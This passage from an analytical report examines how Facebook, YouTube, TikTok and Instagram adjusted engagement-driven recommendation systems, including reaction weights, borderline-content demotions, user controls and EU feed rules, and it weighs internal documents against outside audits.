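The score also depended on people other than Juan. A component called "downstream MSI" raised a post's score if the model predicted that people would comment on or share it as it passed down a chain of reshares. An article Juan had no wish to comment on could still appear near the top of his feed, because his cousins and their colleagues were likely to argue about it once he had reshared it. The relationship multipliers probably did little to prevent this, because each link in such a chain usually joins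 people who know each other, even if none of them knows the author. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

High weights could also make the company's demotions ineffective. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post investigation of the same documents, reports that Facebook tended to set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt, as high as 600 for live video. An average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. A demotion could cut a score in half. This pushed most posts far down the feed, but a post with a billion points still had half a billion and stayed at the top. Facebook capped the weight on live video at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol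 in January 2021.

### Warnings from staff, publishers and parties

Some employees expected the problem. Nieman Lab (2021) quotes one who asked whether counting reactions five times as much as likes would put more controversial posts than agreeable ones in the feed.

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were going viral. He pointed to a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with one another about race. BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care were not spreading, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. BuzzFeed also had a commercial interest, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

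Facebook's data partly supported Peretti. In November 2018 an internal researcher found that links to BuzzFeed drew more clicks when the posts carrying them had more negative comments. The pattern also appeared among 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is only a correlation, and a big, upsetting news story would produce both the clicks and the comments. The researcher worried that some publishers would notice the pattern and exploit it.

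Political parties said the new ranking pushed them toward more negative posts. In an internal report from April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement, and that they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints to Facebook.

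These accounts offer some evidence of how people who post for a living respond when everyone's feed changes, which experiments with a few thousand users could not show. They are much weaker evidence than an experiment. A party that wants to campaign negatively has a good reason to blame Facebook for it, and the researchers had no country where the feed stayed the same to use as a comparison. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43%, but the count begins with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which would have made people angrier under any ranking. Still, the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and parties in several countries with quite different politics gave similar accounts.

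### The "angry" reaction

The documents cover the "angry" reaction in more detail than any of the other repairs that followed. Facebook had added five emoji reactions to the like button in 2016, which were "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 each counted as five likes, on the theory that choosing an emoji took more effort and signalled a stronger feeling. The model could not distinguish positive feelings from negative ones. Zuckerberg encouraged users to press "angry" to show that they disliked something, although doing so would bring them more of it.

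| Period | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| After the 2018 cut | 4 | 4 |
| Earlier in 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| From autumn 2020 | 0 | 2 |

The 2018 cut treated all the emoji alike. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts, low-quality news and anti-vaccine material. That April the company introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionately many angry reactions, but it is unclear from the documents where it applied or whether it worked.

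By July, staff were proposing to cut the weight of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. A later version kept "love" and "sad" at four likes because they were safer. An employee described this as an easy fix that raised fewer policy concerns than trying to detect toxic comments. The change depended on senior managers accepting that different reactions could have different values. At the last minute, the managers declined to extend the measures worldwide. "The voice of caution won out", a staff member wrote afterwards, "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Employees raised the idea again later that year, and one suggested removing the "angry" button, but the weights did not change.

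Further research found that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. In 2020 Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 points. A proposal from that July set "angry" at zero, after its authors had asked the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable". Merrill and Oremus report that the company made the change in September, while Metz cites an internal post that scheduled it for around 1 October.

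After Facebook set the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less "graphic violence". According to one of the documents, users' level of activity did not change. A Facebook spokesperson told the Post that the weight was still zero a year later.

Merrill and Oremus don't give the size of these reductions or explain how the data scientists measured them. If Facebook ran an A/B test, the comparison should be sound. Comparing the weeks before and after would be unreliable, because the company also raised the weights of "love" and "sad" and stopped counting single-character comments in the same round of changes. It was also making its emergency changes for the election around that time.

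If the finding is right, not every correction reduces engagement. This one probably had little effect on how much people used Facebook because angry reactions contributed so few points to the metric. In a typical week in 2020, people pressed "like" 63 billion times, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. At 1.5 points each, angry reactions supplied about 0.8% of the points from those three buttons, and a smaller share of the whole metric, which also counted comments and shares.

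The Cato Institute used the same figures to argue that "love" had far more influence on the feed than "angry". Love did have more influence overall, but angry reactions were concentrated on the posts Facebook was trying to limit, so they could still make a large difference to those posts. An operator that wants corrections that do little harm to its business could look for other signals that add little to overall engagement but are much more common on harmful posts.

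The change had another possible drawback besides lower activity. During the debate, staff argued that anger is a core human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Such posts presumably lost some reach along with the misinformation, but the published accounts don't measure how much.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the delay of more than a year between the July 2019 proposal and the final cut. The recorded objection was to treating emotions differently, and Facebook had reason to be nervous about appearing to take sides. In June 2018 senior Republicans had met its executives to complain about the new ranking, and Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, thought "healthy" was a cover word for reducing the reach of conservative videos. By contrast, Facebook acted quickly when MSI threatened growth. In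 April 2018 it found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India. By the end of September it had chosen 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and recommended video, the kind of material that later displaced friends' posts elsewhere too.

### Removing the downstream prediction

Engagement mattered much more in the argument over reshares. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Others later focused on the downstream prediction. Early tests showed that reducing its role for civic and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. The published accounts don't include the size of the effect.

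The correction worked only where a classifier could recognise a post as being about civic matters or health. In many of the countries that Facebook considered at risk of violence, the civic classifier missed too much, according to Facebook's *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal plan. Its authors proposed a month-long test in most of the highest-risk countries, leaving out the United States. It had three versions, with 3% of users divided among them and another 1% as a control group:

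- removing the downstream share prediction for all posts, whatever their subject
- slowing down posts that were moving quickly along a chain of reshares
- demoting posts that were two or more reshares away from the original

None of these measures requires anyone to decide whether a particular post is harmful. The authors thought this made the measures more thorough and easier to defend. In crises such as those in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, they had found that such measures caught the most content that might lead to violence. However, they intended the measures for emergencies, and planned to track MSI and sessions alongside misinformation and inflammatory posts.

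Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the removal beyond civic and health posts and the few countries where changes were already under way. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote to colleagues in April 2020. He was open to testing the idea, but she added that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This condition made MSI a guardrail metric for a correction to MSI itself. The downstream prediction was meant to find posts that would generate comments and reshares, which MSI counted, so removing it would tend to lower MSI even if every lost comment was an insult. A fairer test would have been to ask people whether they were glad to have had the conversations that disappeared. Facebook had at least experimented with something similar, since Cameron and colleagues list an internal document on evaluating changes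 to MSI by surveying people about individual comments.

Zuckerberg's concern had some basis. Friends also talk to each other in comments, and a broad change would have prevented some of those conversations too. Hagey and Horwitz don't report how much MSI or misinformation would have fallen, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction in misinformation would have justified the loss of MSI.

In the House January 6th Select Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen still described MSI and downstream MSI as core parts of the ranking, but she had left Facebook by then and said only that she knew of no significant changes. The company had announced in August 2021 that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. It later ranked news and politics lower in general, a much blunter measure than changing a weight. *Changes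 to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025), a study of 40 outlets, found that reactions to posts by news organisations fell by 78% over that period.

### The weight on comments

Facebook also cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 in 2020 but kept the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix may have backfired, as the original change did, because publishers who wanted reach now had even more reason to provoke comments. A former social media producer at Fox News described deliberately posting divisive material to attract comments. Narayanan says only further documents could confirm that the fix backfired.

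In the example of Juan's feed, suppose that his likely reaction is "love" for the spaniel and "angry" for the article, and that a significant comment still earns 30 points. With the reaction weights from autumn 2020, the spaniel scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70 and the article scores 0.05 + 0 + 0.90 = 0.95. The article still ranks first, though its lead has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.25. Setting "angry" to zero would change the order only for posts with closer scores, or for those that drew a great many angry reactions and few comments.

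### Facebook's reply

A Facebook spokesperson told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account. She said that MSI was based on significant internal and external research, and that the company had run three tests at different strengths before the launch. Hagey and Horwitz's account of the well-being research supports part of this. But tests on a subset of users, like the browser-extension experiments, could not have shown how publishers and political parties would respond.

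Facebook's October 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, argues that American polarization began rising decades before social media existed and has fallen in several countries where social media use is high. It concludes that a ranking change on one platform "cannot explain wider societal polarization". The experiments on feeds are broadly consistent with this, since they found either small effects on political attitudes or no detectable ones.

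Facebook's data scientists had mostly complained more narrowly about which posts the formula promoted and what it encouraged publishers and political parties to write. The memo includes a small concession on this point, that the change made people more likely to see posts from a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed engineering, went further when he explained the August 2021 tests to the Journal. He said Facebook had come to feel that the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

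## Replacing the metric and demoting content: YouTube

After 2018, Facebook kept one formula and adjusted the numbers inside it. YouTube made two other kinds of correction. In 2012, and again around 2016, it replaced the main quantity its recommender maximized. From January 2019, it left that quantity alone and demoted a category of videos it calls "borderline".

### From views to watch time

YouTube's suggestions originally favoured videos that attracted clicks. YouTube's essay *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) illustrates the problem with the example of a tennis fan who wants footage of a Wimbledon match in 2011. The fan clicks on a video that seems to show highlights and finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match. The next suggested video shows another fan talking. Each disappointing click counted as a view, so uploaders gained from misleading titles and pictures.

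In March 2012 YouTube began to favour suggestions that lengthened the whole viewing session, and it later announced the same change for search. Views immediately fell by 20%. But the time people spent watching immediately rose, and Business Insider reported in 2015 that it had grown by 50% a year since the switch. YouTube told uploaders in 2012 that more watching meant more revenue, so the company probably lost no income by fixing the fault, although it lost views, the measure it was abandoning.

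Watch time was flawed too, because people can watch for hours and regret it. In the 2021 essay, the engineer admitted to staying up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. Bergen and Shaw reported in *YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (2019) that critics inside and outside the company said the metric also rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. YouTube says it has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average. But an average doesn't settle the matter, because a personalised recommender can show a video mainly to the few people who will watch it for a long time.

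### From watch time to satisfaction

A YouTube spokeswoman told Bergen and Shaw that the company changed its recommendations in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judges by surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. The surveys ask viewers to rate a video from one to five stars, and time spent on the video counts as "valued watchtime" only if the rating is four or five. Most viewings produce no survey answer, so a model predicts what the viewer would have said. Engineers test the model on survey answers that they kept out of its training, but they can't tell from this test whether people who ignore surveys feel the same as people who answer them.

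The table shows how each metric would rank four videos for a tennis fan who suspects that the sport is corrupt. The clicks, minutes and ratings are invented. Expected minutes are the chance of a click times the minutes watched, and valued minutes are that result times the chance of a high rating. (YouTube combines many more signals and says that it has no set formula.)

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched | Chance of 4 or 5 stars | Expected minutes | Valued minutes |
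|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | **0.20** | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Players losing their tempers | 0.10 | 20 | 0.30 | **2.00** | 0.60 |
| Match highlights | 0.10 | 12 | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.96 |
| "The final was rigged" | 0.10 | 15 | 0.90 | 1.50 | **1.35** |

Ranking by clicks puts videos with misleading thumbnails first, and ranking by watch time puts videos of tantrums first. Ranking by valued watch time avoids both problems but still promotes videos that mislead viewers and satisfy them. YouTube acknowledges in its essay that someone may be very satisfied with videos claiming that the Earth is flat, and says it still doesn't want to recommend them.

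Becca Lewis, a researcher at Stanford, gave Bergen and Shaw a real example. Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy, had more than 30 likes for every dislike on its five latest videos. Ratings can also be unfairly low, as in December 2018, when many viewers pressed "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year because they were angry about its policies for creators.

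Outsiders know much less about the results of this second change. The 2021 essay says that views fell 20% in 2012 but gives no equivalent figure for the move to satisfaction. In April 2019 Bergen and Shaw reported that YouTube had also introduced an internal metric called "quality watch time" and had not yet settled how it worked. The company would not say whether it had abandoned watch time.

### How the demotion works

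YouTube had already demoted sensational tabloid videos in 2015, when they began appearing on home pages. Over the next two and a half months, watch time was 0.5% higher than it was without the demotion, so this change, like Facebook's change to the "angry" reaction, apparently did not reduce activity.

On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the Earth is flat, and blatantly false claims about events such as 9/11. The company expected the change to affect less than 1% of its content. The videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. According to YouTube, the demotion began with a very small set of videos in the United States and had reached every market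 by March 2021.

Outside evaluators first follow public guidelines to judge whether a video is inaccurate or deceptive, whether it is intolerant, and whether it could cause harm. Each video they assess gets up to nine opinions, and doctors advise on medical claims. YouTube combines the answers into a score, trains a classifier to reproduce the evaluators' judgements, and runs it on hundreds of thousands of hours of video a day. The recommender then demotes whatever the classifier marks as borderline. In the tennis example, a demotion that halved the score of the video about rigging, from 1.35 to 0.68, would put the match highlights first. The company would then be overruling the viewer's preference for the video about rigging.

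Demoting content depends on a classifier that can identify it. In 2019 Reza Zadeh, whose company sells video-analysis software, told Bergen and Shaw that such software could find every video about the moon landing but had trouble picking out the ones that disputed it. Language models have since made that distinction much easier, but someone still has to decide which claims count as harmful.

### What fell by 70%

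YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, from December 2019, reports more than 30 changes and "a 70% average drop" in the time Americans spent watching borderline content that came from "non-subscribed recommendations", meaning recommendations of channels the viewer does not subscribe to. According to a footnote, the company compared the 28 days from 17 September to 14 October 2019 with the point in January when it first took action. The footnote doesn't give the length of the January baseline. This is a before-and-after comparison, so changes in the news or in what people uploaded could account for part of the drop.

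The 70% figure leaves out viewing that came from subscriptions, searches and links on other sites. According to the company's essay, these sources supplied most views of borderline content by 2021, which puts a rough upper limit on the fall in total viewing. Suppose people watched 100 hours of borderline video after the change, 49 of them from non-subscribed recommendations. Before a 70% cut, those recommendations would have supplied about 163 hours. If the other 51 hours had stayed the same, the total would have fallen from 214 hours to 100, or by 53%. If non-subscribed recommendations supplied only 20 of the 100 hours, the total would have fallen by 32%.

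YouTube also defined the category, built the classifier and published a percentage without the watch hours used to calculate it. If it used the same classifier to demote videos and to count them, any video the classifier missed would escape demotion and be left out of the count. Uploaders who learned to avoid the label would then make the correction look more successful. In 2021 the company adopted a more informative target of keeping views of borderline content from recommendations below 0.5% of all views, but it said only that the current level was "significantly below 1%".

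### Checking the figure from outside

The best-known independent check is *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, by Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020). Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested next. They then used their own classifier to estimate which of the most frequently suggested videos promoted conspiracy theories. The classifier caught 86% of such videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial.

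Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the suggestions at their peak in late 2018. The share fell steadily from April 2019 and briefly reached 3% around the start of June. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated the share with more weight on suggestions shown beside popular videos, since more people see those suggestions. The weighted share began rising again after May 2019, and by the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the demotion.

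The 40% and 70% figures can both be right. Faddoul and colleagues counted suggestions, whereas YouTube counted time spent watching, and the two used different categories and end dates. YouTube's figure may also overstate the effect of its correction, because its January baseline came just after a boom in conspiracy videos that peaked in late 2018, and some of those videos might have faded anyway.

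The demotion was also uneven. Faddoul and colleagues found few suggestions about miracle cures, the flat Earth or 9/11, the three subjects YouTube had publicly named, and none promoting conspiracies about the new coronavirus. But YouTube kept suggesting videos about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in government. Ten channels' share of the conspiracy suggestions fell from over 20% to under 0.5%, while the share from five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from under 0.5% to 25%.

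Faddoul and colleagues think the rising channels benefited from being on a list of trusted sources. Their classifier may also have overstated the rise, because it relied most on viewers' comments. A documentary about space can attract comments about aliens without endorsing those comments.

The paper gives three possible explanations for the rebound. Uploaders may have learned how to avoid the demotion, YouTube may have automated a manual process, or it may have relaxed its criteria because engagement fell or users complained. These explanations have very different implications for whether an operator keeps a correction in place, and only YouTube's records could distinguish them.

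YouTube spokesperson Farshad Shadloo objected that results from logged-out sessions did not represent what actual users experience, according to the News Literacy Project's *YouTube's efforts to restrain conspiracy theories have mixed results*. The criticism is fair, because the researchers had no viewing history for YouTube to personalise from, and they acknowledged that people who often watch conspiracy videos would be shown more of them. But the objection applies equally to audits that favour the company. Tubefilter (2019) reports that Narayanan raised it against a logged-out audit by Ledwich and Zaitsev, who had concluded that YouTube's algorithm did not radicalise people.

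### Audits with real users

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues largely avoid this objection in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (2023). From July to December 2020, they used a browser extension to record what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them. Among people who did not already subscribe to "alternative" or extremist channels, only 3% watched a video from one after YouTube recommended it. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels.

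This is good evidence that by late 2020 YouTube rarely led newcomers to such channels, but weaker evidence that the demotion caused this, because Chen and colleagues had no data from before 2019. Browsing records from 2016 to 2019 had already shown that a few people did most of the viewing.

The exemption for subscribers matters more in these data than the 70% figure suggests. People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 55% of views of extremist videos and 61% of views of alternative ones. When people watched an alternative channel, nearly half of YouTube's recommendations were for other alternative videos. Chen and colleagues raise the possibility that susceptible people had become radicalised before the 2019 changes. If YouTube's old recommendations had led some of them to subscribe, the demotion came too late to undo that.

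Personalisation also kept matching doubtful claims with receptive viewers. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 YouTube users in November and December 2020 and found that those most sceptical of the US election result were more likely to be recommended videos about its legitimacy. The users were volunteers, not a representative sample, but one would expect this pattern from a recommender that predicts interest well.

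Most tests have found little drift towards extremes in YouTube's recommendations. In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) had automated accounts follow long trails of recommendations. On a scale from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right), the average score of videos shown to the most right-wing accounts rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. In *The YouTube Algorithm Isn't Radicalizing People*, Reissman and Gardiner describe a later experiment at the University of Pennsylvania that also found the recommender less influential than commonly believed.

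Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets Report* was more critical. Between July 2020 and May 2021, its volunteers flagged 3,362 videos they regretted watching, and 71% of the reports were about videos YouTube had recommended. But YouTube's product chief had said in 2018 that about 70% of what people watched came from recommendations. On those figures, volunteers may have regretted recommended videos about as often as other videos.

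A demotion on one site can also affect what people share elsewhere. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) compared links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit in the months before and after the announcement. On both sites, sharing declined for conspiracy videos that YouTube had probably demoted. But on Reddit, people shared more videos from conspiracy-oriented channels overall, possibly because these channels had moved to milder material that the classifier missed. The researchers had to guess which videos were affected, since YouTube does not identify the ones it demotes.

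### The borderline category in 2025 and 2026

Recent audits have looked for influences that the earlier ones missed. In *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) had 100 automated browsers visit news articles on other sites and then open YouTube. In a browser that allowed tracking, recommendations became slightly closer in wording to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a similarity measure whose maximum is 1. A browser that blocked tracking showed no such increase. The result is preliminary, and a video debunking a claim can score as highly as one repeating it.

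The definition of borderline content has also become less certain, because it depends on YouTube's rules and those have changed. The company retired its separate COVID-19 restrictions in 2024, and in September 2025 it said that creators banned under expired rules on COVID-19 and elections could return, as CBS News reported. A video that YouTube would once have removed might now be borderline or eligible for full recommendation.

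Politicians dispute who influences these decisions. In a letter to YouTube's chief executive, the Democratic congressman Raskin (2025) quoted a company vice president's testimony that the team wrote its guides to misleading content without outside influence. Raskin accused the company of now yielding to the Trump administration. State AG Report's *Republican AGs Press Alphabet on YouTube Moderation Practices* reports that 16 Republican attorneys general asked whether YouTube is still suppressing conservative commentators.

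YouTube has continued to use demotions for new problems. In October 2026 it announced that it would reduce the reach of clips that people copy from others and re-upload to Shorts, its feed of short videos. Clips with meaningful commentary or editing can still spread, according to *YouTube is cleaning up one of the worst parts of Shorts* (Oberoi, 2026). *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company did not give a start date or offer a screen where uploaders could check whether the demotion applied to them.

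### Choosing between a demotion and a new metric

A demotion can work within weeks. A report from Queensland University of Technology, cited by Buntain and colleagues, tracked a group of channels that ranged from white nationalists to conservative and libertarian commentators. Their share of recommendations fell from 7.8% in early February 2019 to 0.4% in the second half of the month. Because the group was so broad, some ordinary political commentary may have lost its audience as well.

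Demoting a small category of content also costs the operator little revenue. Borderline videos made up less than 1% of US viewing, and many advertisers refused to appear beside them. The operator can later remove the demotion without rebuilding anything else.

Replacing the metric takes longer than demoting content, but it affects every video, including harmful kinds that nobody has thought to label. It can also address harms that depend on the viewer's situation. A viewer may enjoy a compilation of tennis tantrums at noon but regret watching it at two in the morning. A classifier that examines only the video can't detect that difference, but a survey of viewers might. Surveys are little help when viewers enjoy being misinformed, so in those cases the operator needs someone other than the viewers to judge the content.

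Either approach might suit the problem of "AI slop", or low-quality generated material. According to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026), YouTube was testing a survey in June 2026 that asked viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seemed like AI slop. Some people who make videos by hand without showing their faces say that YouTube's crackdown already penalises them. If viewers mistake their work for generated material, a classifier trained on the answers would repeat the mistake across the site.

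Evaluating a new metric is harder than evaluating a demotion because the change also replaces the usual measure of success. After 2012, watch time rose and views fell, as one would expect from a system rebuilt to increase watch time. To find out whether viewers were better off, YouTube would have needed a measure that neither version maximized. For example, it could have kept some viewers on the old system and, months later, asked both groups whether they regretted the time they had spent.

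A change of metric is probably also harder to reverse. Bergen and Shaw report that YouTube's metrics guide how it pays staff and builds software, and that the two newer ones also affect search results, advertising and creators' earnings. Once a company has reorganised all of these around a new metric, going back means changing them all again.

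## Giving users controls in place of a new objective

YouTube's demotions and metric changes applied to all its users. Operators often respond to complaints with a smaller change, such as a button, a reminder or an alternative feed that users can choose. The system's objective stays the same, and people who do nothing keep the feed they had.

Offering a control appeals to the operator partly because it barely reduces total use if few people adopt it. The change in total use is roughly the share of people who adopt the control times its effect on each of them. Suppose that a feed without personal recommendations makes people spend 20% less time in an app. Giving it to everyone would reduce total viewing time by 20%, but if only 2% of users choose it, the reduction is 0.4%. (The 20% and 2% figures are invented.) The operator can also tell its critics that users have a choice, even if few of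 them use the control.

The same arithmetic limits the benefit, but the limit also depends on who uses the control. If the 2% suffer no more than anyone else, the control can remove at most 2% of the harm. But if the people who suffer most are also the ones who look for the setting, that 2% might suffer a fifth of the harm, and the control would be a precise correction that cost the company little.

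### Buttons for rejecting recommendations

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, tested YouTube's buttons with 140 automated accounts. In August 2022 each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, militant atheism, the American political left or the American political right. The topic's share of the top ten home page recommendations rose from between 2% and 11% to between 20% and 37%. Each account then spent 40 rounds trying to remove the topic by a single method, while a comparison group only refreshed the page.

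The researchers also surveyed 300 American adults and weighted the answers to match the age and sex of YouTube's users.

| Button | Average change in the topic's share of the home page | Users who knew of it | Had used it against unwanted videos* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not interested" | −88% | 56% | 83% |
| Delete from watch history | −77% | 51% | 54% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | 35% | 81% |
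| "Dislike" on a watched video | −45% | 94% | 38% |

*Among people who knew of the button and had received unwanted recommendations.

The "Not interested" button worked best, and it also removed channels the account had never rejected. "Don't recommend channel" removed the channels it named but left others on the same topic. "Dislike" was less effective, though almost everyone knew about it. If awareness is the same among people who get unwanted recommendations, about 46% of them (0.56 × 0.83) had ever used "Not interested".

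None of the methods significantly reduced the unwanted topic in the suggestions beside a video. Someone could clear the topic from their home page and see it again as soon as they started watching. However, the test video was about that topic, so related suggestions beside it are not very surprising.

The home page results probably overstate how well the buttons work. Few people would reject recommendations as persistently as the automated accounts did, and real users go on watching other things in between. The figure for each method on each topic also comes from only five accounts. Mozilla ran a field study with real users in 2022, which Liu and colleagues summarise. Its browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button and randomly connected each volunteer's button to one of YouTube's own. "Don't recommend channel" worked best in that study, but the volunteers generally thought YouTube's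 controls were ineffective. Mozilla measured how closely new recommendations resembled the rejected videos, not a whole topic's share of recommendations, which may explain why a different button worked best.

### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

A time reminder conflicts with the business more directly than a feedback button, because it works only if people use the app less. The best evidence about such a reminder comes from Kentucky's October 2024 lawsuit against TikTok. The filing's redactions were faulty, and reporters at Kentucky Public Radio recovered the hidden passages by copying and pasting them. NPR then described the passages in *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024).

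TikTok built a tool that, by default, showed teenagers a prompt after 60 minutes of use in a day. In the company's experiment, their average time on the app fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. Louisville Public Media (2024) reported that, according to the lawsuit, the company did not redesign the tool to make it more effective.

TikTok had been willing to lose more than that. According to the complaint by the Kentucky Attorney General (2024), the company's research chief, Zhu Wenjia, would accept a 5% drop in time spent by minors and excessive users, as long as they kept coming back to the app. For these teenagers, 5% would have been more than five minutes a day. Staff did not expect a large effect, since the feature was "only improving awareness and is not an intervention". ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that the company planned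 to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. The prompt had almost no effect, and this did not lead to a review.

TikTok judged the tool by three measures other than reduced time on the app, according to ABC News, the first being whether press coverage of the tool made people trust TikTok more. An employee wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent", and added that the aim was a better experience that would bring people back. TikTok's spokesman replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. That could well be true of a chat message quoted in a plaintiff's filing, but it is a weaker objection to the result of an experiment.

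The average may hide a useful effect on a few people. If one teenager in 20 stopped half an hour earlier and the rest ignored the prompt, the average would also fall by a minute and a half. But for the effect to be useful, heavy users would have to be among those who responded, and another TikTok document gives a reason to doubt that they were: "Minors do not have executive function to control their screen time". Material released by the Nebraska Attorney General contains a similar admission. The prompt relied on teenagers to stop themselves, although TikTok thought they were the users least able to do so. The European Commission has since criticized TikTok's time-management tools as well, in a preliminary view.

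### Hidden like counts

Instagram first considered hiding like counts for everyone. It started hiding them from some users in Canada in the spring of 2019 and extended the test, known internally as Project Daisy, to the United States that November. Viewers could no longer see how many likes a post had, but the person who posted it still could, according to *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023), which draws on Meta's internal documents. The company wanted to relieve teenagers' stress about likes and improve its own reputation.

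The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that the experiment had not improved teenagers' well-being by the company's own broad measures, and that staff had told Zuckerberg so in 2020. Executives still argued for a launch because they expected the press and parents to welcome it. In May 2021 the company let all Instagram and Facebook users hide the counts, which stayed visible by default.

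The Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2023) gives a different account in its lawsuit against Meta. Under the heading "Vetoing 'Project Daisy'", it lists the project among steps that it alleges the company rejected despite knowing they could reduce harm to young people. The two accounts may be compatible, because hiding like counts could make people compare themselves less over likes without changing a general measure of well-being, which depends on much else in a teenager's life.

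The option also differed from the test in that it reaches only users who look for it, while the test hid other people's counts from users who had not asked for it. Some of the pressure also comes from what friends can see. A girl who hides the count on her own photo while all her friends display theirs may worry that they will assume the number is low. If so, an optional setting would leave her with a problem that the same rule for everyone would have solved. Hiding a count also doesn't change the weight given to predicted likes, so Instagram could keep ranking posts as before. The default came up again in Meta's 2026 settlement with the US states, which also covers a feed option.

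### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option for each of their recommender systems that does not use profiling. Profiling means automated analysis of personal data, such as a user's past behaviour. Article 27 requires platforms to let users select and change their preferred option at any time, through a function that is "directly and easily accessible" from the section where the ranking happens. Neither article requires the option without profiling to be the default or regulates the objective of the profiled feed.

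Facebook and Instagram had chronological feeds, but the apps went back to the feed based on profiling whenever a user closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over this in September 2025. The group said that people who switched to the chronological feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages (Bits of Freedom, 2025).

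The Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta on 2 October 2025. It found that making people choose again and again caused "choice fatigue", and considered this a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that Article 25 of the same law forbids (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). The court gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choice when they moved around the apps or reopened them, and to make the alternative easier to find. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

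Meta said the work would take six to twelve months (Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*), but it took about three. The case had been urgent because of the Dutch election on 29 October, but the day before the vote the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

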